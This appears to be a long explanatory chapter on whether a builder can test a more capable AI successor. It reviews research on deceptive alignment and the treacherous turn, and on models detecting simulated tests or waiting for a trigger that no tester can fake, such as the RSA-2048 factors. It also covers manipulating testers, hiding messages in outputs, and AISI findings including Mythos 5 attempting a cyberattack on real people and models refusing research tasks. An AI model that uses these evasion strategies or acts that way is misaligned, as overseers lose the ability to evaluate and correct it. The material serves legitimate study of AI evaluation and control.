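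The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A weak AI system with unwelcome goals has good reason to cooperate, because people would otherwise shut it down, and it may cooperate better as it gets smarter. Once nobody can stop it, that reason disappears. Bostrom called this change a "treacherous turn". A long record of good behaviour, even an improving one, is therefore poor evidence of friendly goals, because a friendly system would build up the same record. The machine that Fallenstein and Soares designed that year ignores such records and requires a proof for every new suggestion.

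Bostrom's system turns when it is strong enough to win. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, considers systems that turn once they expect not to be modified again, which may happen long before they have much power. The paper calls this hypothetical behaviour deceptive alignment and examines the conditions it would require.

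### The premises

In one example, a robot moves on a three-by-three grid. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. The robot knows that there are five runs, that the trainers will change its goal to A if it goes to B in either of the first two, and that they won't change its goal after that.

| Runs 1 and 2 | Runs 3 to 5 | Visits to B |
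|---|---|---|
| The robot goes to B in run 1. The trainers change its goal, and it goes to A in run 2. | It goes to A. | 1 |
| The robot goes to A both times, and the trainers change nothing. | It goes to B. | 3 |

The robot waits only because its goal covers later runs. If it cared only about the present run, it would go to B at once and the trainers would notice. A builder might therefore prefer successors that care only about the current task, but a successor that runs a company has to accept costs this year for profits next year. Hubinger and colleagues think training is most likely to produce long-term goals in settings like this, where actions in one episode affect the next. Short-term goals are not entirely safe either. A reward-seeking network may care only about its present score and still pass, and the test doesn't show what it will do when nobody is scoring it.

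The robot also knows the rules, whereas a real successor would have to work out that somebody is selecting it, and roughly for what. Training can teach it this gradually, because each thing it learns about what earns a high score helps raise its score. The successor can also infer it from its inputs. For example, a program that forecasts technology shares may need data about current AI, and those data may describe how people train and select systems like it. The builder could withhold the data, but the forecasts would be worse.

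The robot must also value later visits to B enough to wait for them. Suppose the value it places on a visit falls by a fixed proportion with each run of delay. It will then prefer three late visits to one immediate visit only if a visit in each run is worth more than about 68 percent of a visit in the run before. The robot must also expect its trainers' control to end. If it wrongly believes that training ended after the first run, it will go to B in the second and reveal its goal.

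A builder can weaken this last premise by keeping the power to correct the successor after deployment. This may work well with a successor no more capable than the builder. A more capable one might find a way to remove that power, and if it expects to, it again has a reason to wait.

A successor that shares the builder's goals can also meet all these conditions. It cares about what happens after the test, knows that the builder will delete it if it fails, and can do more for the builder's goals if it survives. The conditions therefore explain why a successor with other goals would behave like one that shares the builder's, but they don't show that a given successor has other goals.

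### Whether training would produce such a successor

According to Hubinger and colleagues, a system can acquire knowledge of the intended goal in two ways. Training may change the system's own goal until it matches the intended one. Or the system may keep its original goal and learn the intended one as a fact about its surroundings, as a student learns what an examiner likes. Its scores rise in both cases.

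Once a system does well because it knows what its trainers want, its own goal hardly affects its answers, so training leaves that goal roughly as it was. Many wrong goals lead to the same answers as the right one on the training tasks, so Hubinger and colleagues expect that a goal preserved this way will usually be a wrong one. They add that a deceptive system needn't store a full description of the intended goal, because it can look up the details in its surroundings. That could give the system an advantage if training favours simple networks.

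However, a deceptive system must also watch for chances to defect while it does its task, so training that rewards speed should favour a system that shares its trainers' goals. It is unclear how much this matters, since the extra work may be negligible on a hard task.

The outcome may also depend on whether a system learns what its trainers want before its own goal has changed much. This may happen because present training methods make only a small adjustment after each mistake. An adjustment can also teach the system to plan better, so that its trainers no longer see any mistakes. If a system is caught deceiving its testers less often after a change in its training, it may have become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at judging when they would catch it. Cold Takes compares this uncertainty to that around Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually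 clean while many of his competitors were caught using drugs.

The number of possible wrong goals is a good reason to take deceptive alignment seriously, but a builder can't use it to calculate how likely deceptive alignment is. Training doesn't draw a goal at random from a list, and nobody knows much about which goals it reaches easily. Hubinger and colleagues call their own analysis speculative.

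### Recognising the simulation

The most obvious way for a successor with other goals to pass is to detect the test and behave as required only while it lasts, which can take very little intelligence. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to use their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, as Cold Takes recounts. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers intended the deception, so the software only had to distinguish a laboratory from a road.

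To pass the test with other goals, a successor would need a motive of its own and a difference it can detect between the test and real use. Hubinger and colleagues list several possible differences: the test may be shorter, or during the test the successor may have fewer memories or lack good opportunities to act against its makers.

Soares doubts that people could keep a much more capable successor from telling whether it was in a simulation. He suggests imagining that slow and rather dim aliens own a copy of your mind and run it through nested simulations, and asking how you would know that you had finally got out. One clue would be size, because only the real world is big enough to explain where you and the aliens came from. The real world also contains far more computing power than your mind, which you could confirm by experimenting with, say, flowing water.

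A successor might also recognize a simulated test by how the world reacts to it. If it trades shares by a strategy that no human understands, the builder can easily invent a billion trades in response, but would struggle to invent the ones real people would have made. Artificial worlds also tend to be full of arbitrary details. Soares thinks the computer game Minecraft may well be more complicated to describe than the laws of physics, and the English writing in it is evidence of makers outside the game.

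One reply is that the builder controls everything the successor sees. This reply is strong for the register puzzles, where a network that receives only a sum and a product gets none of Soares's clues. But the builder then has to keep the successor's inputs just as narrow after deployment. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if deployment may never differ detectably from training, the successor can't work on truly new problems, which are usually the reason for wanting a more capable successor.

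The builder could go further and alter the successor's thoughts, inserting a false memory of a convincing result whenever the successor checked how big its world was. Soares grants that this is possible in principle. In practice, the builder would have to find every relevant thought and keep doing so as the successor got smarter. He argues that anyone who understood a mind that well could give it the right goals instead of fooling it. That seems plausible for a successor that reasons about the whole world, but nobody has done the relevant research, and hiding one fact from a system might turn out to be easier than choosing its goals.

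A different reply is that a successor can recognise a test without having bad goals. A learner driver knows which drive is the driving test, and most people who pass go on to drive reasonably well. A successor that shares the builder's goals could notice Soares's clues just as easily. But because of those clues, the builder can't be sure that the successor isn't behaving well because it is being tested.

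### Behaving well whenever in doubt

A successor doesn't have to recognise the test if it loses little by behaving well until it is sure the test is over. Suppose the network that values primes expects to run for 100 years, and to know after one year whether it is in the real world. If it starts looking for primes at once, it gets 100 years of primes in the real world but none in a test. If it waits for a year, it gets 99 years either way, assuming it passes. Waiting is therefore better if it thinks the probability that it is in a test is above 1 percent.

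This strategy works only if the successor is patient and expects to eventually be sure that the test is over. If it never becomes sure, it may keep solving puzzles forever, like the procrastinating agents that never press the button, and the builder will get good work from a successor with the wrong goals.

A successor that can never tell training from deployment may still misbehave. Hubinger and colleagues note that it may defect at random with some probability. It may also wait for an opportunity that is valuable enough to justify the risk and too rare to be likely to come up in training. To catch this, a builder would have to guess what the opportunity looks like and stage it convincingly.

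### Waiting for a sign the tester cannot produce

A more cautious successor could behave well until it sees something that no tester could have faked. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model could tell deployment from training by a result that is very hard to compute during training but that somebody will probably compute later. Their example is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody knew those primes when the paper was written.

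Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but checking that 89 times 97 is 8,633 takes a few seconds. When the number has 617 digits, a computer can still multiply the factors almost instantly, but no known method could find them on the computers of the time.

Suppose the successor solves every puzzle correctly until somebody shows it two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048. The builder can simulate a city, the news of 2050, or a report that a mathematician has factored the number, but it can't fake the factors, because the successor can multiply them to check. To run the one test that would expose the successor, the builder must first factor RSA-2048. It can't guess the factors, since there are more than 10<sup>300</sup> primes of the right size.

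Checking something is easier than finding it, which helps a weak builder with a strong successor's proofs. In a simulated test, this works against the builder because the successor does the checking.

This strategy demands less of the successor than recognising a simulation does. The successor must be able to multiply, remember its rule and wait. The wait is a drawback, since the factors may not appear for decades, or ever. If the builder obtains the factors, it can show them to the successor in a simulation, but it would have to know which of countless possible numbers the successor had chosen.

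The example defeats tests of behaviour, but a builder that reads the program might notice a 617-digit number in it. In a trained network, the rule could be very hard to find. The successor can also still be deceived. An outside tester can't fake the evidence, but a builder that can alter the successor's internal calculations could make it accept a wrong product, even without knowing the factors.

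Soares anticipates this too. A suspicious successor could factor a large number with the computing power its surroundings seem to offer, then rely on the factors in many unrelated decisions. False factors would cause errors throughout its work, and the builder would have to hide them all.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the RSA rule by accident. But a successor that plans could devise a similar rule, and so could a person who wanted to hide a fault in the successor.

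### Influencing the tester or the test's machinery

A successor may also pass because it has changed the test. To do this, it needs a way to influence the people who judge it or the machinery that records its behaviour. It doesn't need far-reaching goals. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the agent that got a perfect score by deleting the markers was only improving its result on a task.

Programmers can stop a successor from pursuing goals beyond the test by shutting it down or deciding not to deploy it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect that in extreme cases it might try to manipulate them. To do that, it would need skill at persuasion and some contact with them, such as a written explanation of its answers. The builder can limit this contact, but may need those explanations to grade answers it doesn't fully understand.

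Hubinger and colleagues also consider a system that influences its own training by making itself work badly whenever training changes its goal, so that training adjusts something else. They raise this only as a possibility, and it would take detailed knowledge of the system's own workings and of the training method.

A builder can often detect interference with the machinery by keeping a separate record that the successor cannot reach. It is harder to detect that a successor has persuaded someone, because the person who would have to report it now believes the successor.

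### Passing sincerely and changing later

A successor may pass the test with the goals the builder intended and acquire others afterwards. This can happen without the successor deceiving anyone or suspecting a test, as long as its goals can change. The clearest case is a successor that keeps learning after deployment. If its users reward it for flattering them, further training may slowly change its goal from giving right answers to winning approval.

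Everitt and colleagues' result is partly reassuring, because an agent that evaluates changes by its current goals will not deliberately adopt worse ones. But even if the agent passed its own test without deception, it may pass on the wrong goals by mistake when it trains the next generation, as Salib's metal-bending machine does.

Gaining power might also change a successor's goals, but researchers know too little about how AI systems represent goals to predict whether it would. A more realistic test wouldn't help, because the successor wouldn't have the new goal yet. The builder can freeze the successor's parameters after the test, which stops it learning, or retest it periodically. Later tests have all the same difficulties as the first, and by then the successor may have more power to influence the result.

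### Test awareness in current systems

Current AI systems often suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

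An earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), shows how the institute builds such tests. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. The task might be to write training data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself, and the assistant had opportunities to do the work badly on purpose. In some versions, the model to be changed was the assistant itself. A second AI model simulated the users and the software tools' responses.

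The researchers counted how often a model mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 percent of cases when it could reason before answering, and a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1 percent. AISI has since expanded its tests, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the 96 percent for Mythos 5.2. The newer rate may be higher because the newer scenarios look more like tests, or because the newer model is more likely to flag the same scenarios as tests.

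Souly and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two transcripts came from a test. When the task was routine programming, the models could hardly distinguish a simulation from AISI's real use of Claude. The best model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models did better when the simulation contained the research tasks with opportunities for sabotage, so some of the suspicion comes from the task itself, however realistic the rest of the simulation is.

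How to interpret the 96 percent depends on how often the model also suspects a test during real jobs. Suppose it suspects a test in 96 percent of tests and 5 percent of real jobs. If tests and jobs are equally common, its suspicions are right about 95 percent of the time, so it could use them to decide when to behave. If the same tasks made it suspicious in 90 percent of real jobs, its suspicions would be right only about 52 percent of the time. Souly and colleagues similarly point out that if a task itself causes the suspicion, the model would also be suspicious when it met that task in deployment, so the test would still represent its real behaviour fairly well.

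In this method, the simulating model can rewind a conversation and try again, and it often does so after the model being tested refuses or mentions a test. As a side effect, the final version may be one in which the tested model no longer suspects a test, or one in which it still does but no longer shows it.

Counting how often a model suspects it is being tested doesn't show whether the suspicion changed its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an Anthropic procedure that tries to measure this. An investigator inspects the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that treating the situation as a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. An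 earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. That figure uses a lower threshold, because it counts transcripts in which the model considered the possibility without necessarily acting on it.

cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. The complaint is fair. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or it might point out the suspicion and carry on as before. Anthropic's guidance for Claude allows it to mention a suspected test and asks it to behave the same way regardless.

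凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, mentions that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when OpenAI told them that a monitor was watching. That shows the agents were sensitive to observation, which isn't the same as hiding other goals.

In another case, a model's reasoning that it was in a simulation accompanied worse behaviour. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief may therefore have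 been more an excuse than a cause. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model suspects a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Their training could have improved, or they could have been more aware of being evaluated. Comparing runs where the model suspects a test with runs where it doesn't wouldn't settle this, because the two groups probably differ in other ways, such as how tempting the bad action is. Researchers would have to change what the model believes while keeping the task the same, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about the grader.

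The premise that a successor understands its situation seems increasingly likely to hold for current models. There is much less evidence for the other premises. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, though two frequently refused to help with the research. They caution that a model might sabotage such work only when highly confident of escaping detection, and their test might not have caught it.

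## Keeping the successor from knowing whether it is being tested

A successor whose goals differ from its builder's can pass every test if it behaves well until it knows that the tests are over, so the builder might try to keep it from ever knowing. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, worked out mathematically how much this would help. In their model, the builder makes the tests look exactly like the real task and starts every run from the same stored copy of the successor, so that it remembers no earlier run.

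### The model

The successor can take a good action or a bad one. In the register puzzles, for example, these could be solving the puzzle and writing a wrong pair. The builder can recognise a bad action in a test, but it cannot do the task itself, and it cannot restrict or punish the successor. An aligned successor has the same payoffs as the builder, and a misaligned one prefers the bad action.

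| | Good action after deployment | Bad action after deployment | No deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder and aligned successor | *G* | −1 | 0 |
| Misaligned successor | −1 | *R* | 0 |

Both *G* and *R* are positive. The builder gains $20 from a solved puzzle and loses $1,000 from a wrong pair, so *G* is 0.02. *R* measures what a misaligned successor gains from the bad action against what it loses by taking the good one. Actions in a test have no payoff of their own. The builder runs *N* tests and then follows a deployment rule it fixed beforehand, such as deploying only after *N* good results.

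If the successor knows when it is being tested, the tests can't show whether it is aligned. A misaligned successor loses nothing by acting well in a test, so it passes just as an aligned one would and takes the bad action after deployment.

### What changes when the successor cannot remember

An agent has imperfect recall if it cannot remember earlier runs and so cannot tell which run it is in. A misaligned successor in this position cannot behave one way in tests and another way after deployment. It has to pick a single probability *g* of taking the good action, and that probability applies in every run. It passes all *N* tests with probability *g*<sup>*N*</sup>, after which it expects *R*(1 − *g*) − *g*. Its expected payoff is therefore

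$$g^N\,\big(R - g(1+R)\big)$$

If *g* is 0, it never passes. If *g* is 1, it always passes but gets −1. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value in between:

$$g = \frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{1+R}$$

With *R* = 1 and a single test, *g* is 1/4, so the successor passes 25 percent of the time. With two tests, *g* rises to 1/3 and the chance of passing both falls to about 11 percent. With ten tests, *g* is 5/11 and the chance of passing all of them is about 0.04 percent. More tests make the successor more careful, but they also give the builder more chances to catch it. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect is always larger.

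How many tests the builder needs depends heavily on *R*.

| *R* | Chance of passing 1 test | 10 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.04% | practically 0 |
| 99 | 50% | 35% | 0.002% |
| 9,999 | 50% | 39% | 33% |

In each run, the successor takes the bad action with a probability of roughly 1/*N* + 1/*R*. The tests catch it reliably only if *N* is several times larger than *R*. But *R* depends on the successor's goals, which the builder doesn't know, so the builder can't be sure how many tests are enough.

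The calculation also assumes that the successor chooses randomly and independently in each run. A deterministic program could get much the same effect by basing its choices on the puzzles, for example by writing a wrong pair only when the product is divisible by 7.

### Whether the successor would keep to its plan

The formula gives the best *g* for a successor that plans before its first run. But the successor might reconsider during a run, and *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) showed that reconsidering can cause problems for forgetful agents. Its example is an absentminded driver who plans his way home from a bar. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and a motel lies beyond both (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and he won't remember whether he has passed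 one.

If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>2</sup>, which is greatest at *p* = 2/3. When he reaches an exit, he may reason that under this plan there is a 60 percent chance it is the first. If he then recalculates the best *p* for the rest of the trip, he gets 1/3. His plan changes even though he has learned nothing new and his goals are the same.

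Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency. They argue that a driver at an exit decides only about that exit and takes his behaviour at the other one as given. Leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, so its expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

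The same check works for the successor with one test and *R* = 1. Under its plan it always reaches the test and reaches deployment one time in four, so in any run it is 80 percent sure that it is in the test. The good action gets it an average of 0.5 later if it is in the test and −1 if it is deployed, for an expected value of 0.2. The bad action gets it nothing in the test and 1 in deployment, which also has an expected value of 0.2. Since the two are equal, it can keep *g* at 1/4. If it reasoned like the driver who changes his mind, and assumed that its present choice also decided the next run, it would want to lower *g* to 1/8.

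Chen and colleagues assume that a strategic successor avoids such reversals. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) supports this assumption by arguing that an AI agent should judge each choice by its effect on the payoff expected at the start. In this example, a successor that broke the assumption would pass only half as often, so the builder would welcome the mistake. Chen and colleagues suggest that a builder might choose how its successor makes decisions with this in mind.

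### Screening and disciplining

Tests under imperfect recall catch many misaligned successors before deployment. They also improve the behavior of those that pass, because these successors take the good action with the same probability, *g*, in deployment as in the tests. In the example with ten tests, a misaligned successor that passes takes the good action 5 times in 11 after deployment.

A builder that knew its successor was misaligned would still gain from deploying it if *g* were above 1/(*G* + 1). For the puzzles this is 98.04 percent, the same break-even rate as for a successor that guesses. The misaligned successor gains from deployment only if *g* is below *R*/(*R* + 1). Both can gain only if *RG* is above 1, which for the puzzles means that *R* is above 50. If *R* is lower, the builder should focus on screening. With enough tests, the builder does almost as well as if it could see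 its successor's goals and deployed only aligned successors.

Suppose instead that *R* is 99, meaning the successor would rather behave well up to 99 percent of the time than not be in use. The builder can take advantage of this by running a very large number of tests and deploying the successor if at least, say, 98.9 percent of the results are good. The successor will almost certainly pass if *g* is slightly above the cutoff and almost certainly fail if it is slightly below, so a misaligned successor chooses a value just above it. As the cutoff approaches 99 percent, the builder's average gain from the misaligned successor approaches 9.80 dollars per puzzle, compared with nothing under perfect screening.

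The builder would then knowingly use a misaligned successor that writes a wrong pair about once every hundred puzzles. That may be acceptable for puzzles, but not where one bad action could be ruinous. In the model, *G* shrinks as the harm from a bad action grows. If the harm is a million times the benefit, disciplining is worth attempting only when *R* is above a million.

### Clues about which run it is

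Tests are hard to disguise perfectly, because a capable successor could use many clues and current models already often suspect a test. Chen and colleagues therefore let the successor see a clue in each run. They prove that screening still becomes perfect as the number of tests grows, provided that every clue the successor might see after deployment also appears in tests with some minimum probability. A misaligned successor must sometimes take the bad action after at least one kind of clue, since otherwise it would only lose by being deployed. That clue keeps appearing in the tests, so the builder eventually catches the successor.

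The builder needs more tests when the successor has good clues about whether it is being tested. Suppose *R* is 1 and each clue indicates either "test" or "deployment" and is right 90 percent of the time. The successor's chance of passing ten tests rises from 0.04 percent to about 35 percent, and the builder needs 100 tests to bring it down to 0.12 percent. If the clues are right 99 percent of the time, the successor passes 100 tests about 37 percent of the time and 1,000 tests about 0.2 percent of the time.

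Screening can fail completely if some sign appears only after deployment, as the factors of RSA-2048 might. Suppose the sign appears in each real run with probability *q*. A successor that takes the bad action only when it sees the sign will pass every test, however many there are. Deployment is then worth *qR* − (1 − *q*) to it, which is positive if *q* is above 1/(*R* + 1). Chen and colleagues find that many tests screen out a misaligned successor only if *q* is below this value. The limit is 50 percent for *R* = 1 but 1 percent for *R* = 99, so a successor with a lot to gain may still find it worthwhile to wait for a rare sign.

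Obvious signs of a test do much less damage than signs that only the real world can produce. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that if most tests are recognizable as tests and deployment is rarely recognizable as deployment, a run with no sign either way is probably real. A misaligned successor will then take the bad action in such a run, and the builder will catch it in the few tests that also lack signs. A builder with limited money should therefore worry more about the real-world signs than about making every test convincing.

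### A random number of tests

The builder can also create uncertainty without altering the successor's memory, by choosing the number of tests at random. Suppose it picks a number from 0 to 99, each equally likely, runs that many tests and deploys the successor if every result is good. The successor remembers its earlier runs but doesn't know whether the next one is real. Each of the 100 possible runs is equally likely to be the real one, and a misaligned successor that waits risks behaving well in that one. Its best choice is to take the bad action in the first run, which means the builder catches it 99 times in 100.

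If the builder draws 0, it has to deploy a successor it has never tested. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the successor is misaligned. The scheme earns it 17 dollars on average, but once it has drawn 0 it expects to lose 82 dollars, so it would rather run a test. A successor that foresees this knows that the first run is a test and behaves well in it. The same reasoning applies to any later run in which the successor planned to misbehave. Chen and colleagues prove that if the successor keeps its memory and the builder cannot commit in advance, the builder does no better with tests than without them.

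Imperfect recall makes this much less of a problem. After enough good results, the builder has good reason to think the successor is aligned and will willingly deploy it, so screening works without commitment. To show this, Chen and colleagues use a notion of equilibrium from Lambert, Marple and Shoham's *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018), because the usual kind may not exist when players forget.

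Disciplining a misaligned successor requires the builder to commit to not deploying it after bad test results. If the successor behaved well enough to be worth deploying, the builder would be tempted to deploy it even after bad results, and the successor would then have no reason to behave well. Without commitment, the builder can do no better than deploying only aligned successors.

### A successor that doesn't mind behaving well

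The screening results also depend on the −1 in the table, which means that a misaligned successor would rather not be in use than take the good action. This assumption seems odd for the network that values prime numbers. It gets no primes from solving a puzzle or from being deleted, so its payoff is 0 either way.

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this case with a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. If a misaligned assistant inserted a flaw in 1 percent of tasks regardless of the consequences, the tests would almost certainly catch it. A strategic assistant that values behaving well and not being in use equally inserts a flaw only about once in 1,000 tasks. It passes all the tests 37 percent of the time and then inserts about ten flaws in the real tasks. A builder that started from even odds should still see a 27 percent chance that the assistant is misaligned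 after it passes.

This assistant lowers its rate of misbehaviour as the number of tests rises. With 10,000 tests, it would insert about one flaw after deployment. But its chance of passing stays at about 37 percent, so beyond a certain point the builder learns nothing more about its goals by adding tests.

A successor may also gain from behaving well. Suppose the good action is worth 1 to it and the bad action 100. Chen and colleagues' formula implies that with 99 or more tests, it does best by always taking the good action. It then passes every test and keeps behaving well after deployment, which they call perfect disciplining. They chose −1 as the value of the good action because they wanted a worst case, and it is the worst case for a builder that cares only about behaviour. For a builder that wants to know the successor's goals, it is the most favourable case, since a successor that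 dislikes behaving well is the easiest to catch. The successor that behaves perfectly in this example still has other goals, and it will act on them if it ever learns for certain that it is in the real world.

The builder must also be able to recognise a bad action. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, which serves the successor's own goals as well as possible without any risk of detection. In the register example, this could be using the order of the two numbers to send a message. A misaligned successor with this option would never simply behave well, and no number of tests would expose it.

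Real tests also cover more than one kind of task. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several scenarios and several rounds of deployment. A successor that writes both essays and code might behave perfectly in every essay, because if it failed there it would lose the chance to misbehave in the code. Finding the best strategy in such problems is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case. Faster methods found good strategies in the benchmarks, usually without a guarantee that they were the best. A builder may therefore be unable to calculate what a strategic successor would do in a realistic test.

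Chen and colleagues also leave out differences in ability. Bergemann, Koh and Morris include them in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), where a designer evaluates a system and then decides which actions to permit. A capable system can pass for a weak one by failing on purpose, but a weak system can't pass for a capable one. If more capable systems have goals closer to the designer's, evaluation can work as well as knowing each system's ability and goals. If their goals are further away, which is the case that makes a builder worry about a more capable successor, evaluation is futile and the designer should permit the same actions to every system.

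### Worlds with no information about ours

Another approach is to raise the successor in a simulated world where it has no idea that anyone could be testing it. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes developing AI in simulation sandboxes, or simboxes, where people could try out designs safely and start again after each failure. His related proposal, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, goes further and describes AI systems that believe, with good reason, that they are human.

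The forum post *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* describes what such a simulated world might need. It would have roughly medieval technology, with no computers or books that mention them. It would also leave out our religious texts, because a successor might behave well for fear of a god and lose its faith after release. People would play some of the characters and give the successor orders, using only text so that a microphone left on by mistake couldn't reveal the simulation. The builder would watch whether the successor still obeyed once it had become more powerful than everyone else there. If it killed the characters instead, the builder would stop the simulation and try another design. A design that passed could create a slightly more intelligent one, which would start in a new copy of the world.

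In Chen and colleagues' model, a misaligned successor in an isolated world treats every run as real and takes the bad action at the first good opportunity, so a few tests might be enough. But if the successor suspects it is being tested, the builder is in a far worse position than with imperfect recall. Chen and colleagues' approach requires tests and deployment to look the same, and an isolated world makes them very different. Because the isolated world has no computers, a suspicious successor could behave well until it saw one.

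Leaving out information about the real world also makes most goals hard to test, because most of the things a builder wants are about the real world. If the successor is supposed to cure malaria, the builder can't state that goal in a simulated world without malaria, or see how the successor would pursue it. Adding malaria, hospitals and laboratories would gradually bring back the information the builder meant to leave out. Purely mathematical goals avoid this problem, since "Find two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12" means the same in any world. But the harm a successor might do while pursuing such a goal still depends on the world it is in.

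The forum post's answer is to test for obedience, on the grounds that doing what somebody wants depends little on the physics or appearance of the world. This is plausible up to a point, since a successor that has learned to ask before doing something drastic may well keep the habit. However, it learned to obey particular characters, and after release it has to work out who takes their place. It might have learned to obey people, or whoever gives it written orders, or the rulers of a kingdom that it now knows never existed. Although these goals produce the same behaviour inside the simulation, they could lead to very different behaviour outside it.

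The post lists seven ways the plan could fail, among them the gap between the two worlds, an escape, and too little text to make the successor intelligent. The last is a serious practical obstacle, because the post calls for people and language models to write a large library about the invented world, with three people checking each text for slips. A builder whose successor starts from an existing language model can't use the method, since that model has already been trained on text about computers, simulations and tests.

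The successor might also resent the deception. The post suggests having characters lie to it and mistreat it to see whether it seeks revenge, but concedes that this could be very cruel if the successor can suffer. Chen and colleagues raise a milder version of this concern about repeatedly running a system with altered memories.

The successor may still be uncertain after release, however. Dunning K. argues in *The Reverse Basilisk* that a successor that has escaped one simulation has strong reason to suspect it is inside another, and might do best to keep behaving well indefinitely. Soares's objection to fooling a capable successor applies here too. The argument also works only if the successor still takes the possibility of a simulation seriously after studying the real world for years, and a successor with a great deal to gain might risk misbehaving anyway.

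## Whether to build a successor that cannot be fully checked

A builder that has proved what it can and run every test its resources allow will usually still be unsure of its successor's goals. It must then choose between deploying the successor anyway and staying as it is.

### How sure the builder has to be

Let staying as it is be worth 10 to the builder, a faithful successor (one that pursues the builder's goals) 100, and an unfaithful one −1,000. If *p* is the probability that the successor is faithful, the builder should deploy it only if

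$$100p - 1{,}000(1-p) > 10$$

This requires *p* to be above 1,010/1,100, or about 92 percent. A builder that is 90 percent sure expects −10 from deployment and should stay as it is, even though the successor is probably fine.

Tests can raise the builder's confidence above this threshold if enough bad successors would fail them. In the earlier case of 500 passed tests, where half of all bad successors would never fail a test, the builder's confidence rises from 90 to 94.7 percent. Deployment is then worth about 42.

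The builder should also consider waiting. Suppose it is 95 percent sure today that the successor is faithful, so that deploying now is worth 45 on average, and a perfect test will be ready next year. If it waits, it will deploy a faithful successor and reject an unfaithful one, which is worth 95.5 on average. It should therefore wait unless the delay would reduce that value by more than about 50.

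If the loss from an unfaithful successor were a million instead of 1,000, the threshold would rise to 99.99 percent. Few builders could tell whether their confidence is 99.99 percent or only 99.9, so at such stakes the calculation mostly shows that they don't know enough to go ahead.

### How the risk grows over many steps

A successor will often build a successor of its own. If each step preserves the original goal with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others, the chance that the goal survives 100 steps is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. To raise that chance to 92 percent, each step must preserve the goal with a probability of about 99.92 percent. The chain is also unlikely to correct itself, because an agent given the wrong goal at step 30 will check step 31 just as carefully against that wrong goal.

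A fixed risk at each step of an endless chain eventually makes failure nearly certain, but the builder can limit the total risk by reducing the risk per step quickly enough. If the builder allows a 4 percent risk at the first step, 2 percent at the second, 1 percent at the third and so on, the total stays below 8 percent however long the chain is, even if the failures are not independent. The statistical certificates of Wu and colleagues use such an error budget to limit the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. But the risk at the tenth step must then be below 0.01 percent, so the later successors, which are the most capable and probably the hardest to test, need the strongest evidence.

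*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) has a less demanding target. It aims to limit the expected share of accepted updates that make an agent unacceptably worse. Before each test, the method sets how much evidence it will require, based on how much of the error budget is left and how many updates it has already accepted. It then compares the old and new versions task by task and accepts the update as soon as there is enough evidence. The paper tests this on agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and other software around a frozen language model. Under a simple rule that accepts any update with a higher score, 45.59 percent of accepted updates were actually worse, compared with 2.78 percent under the new method.

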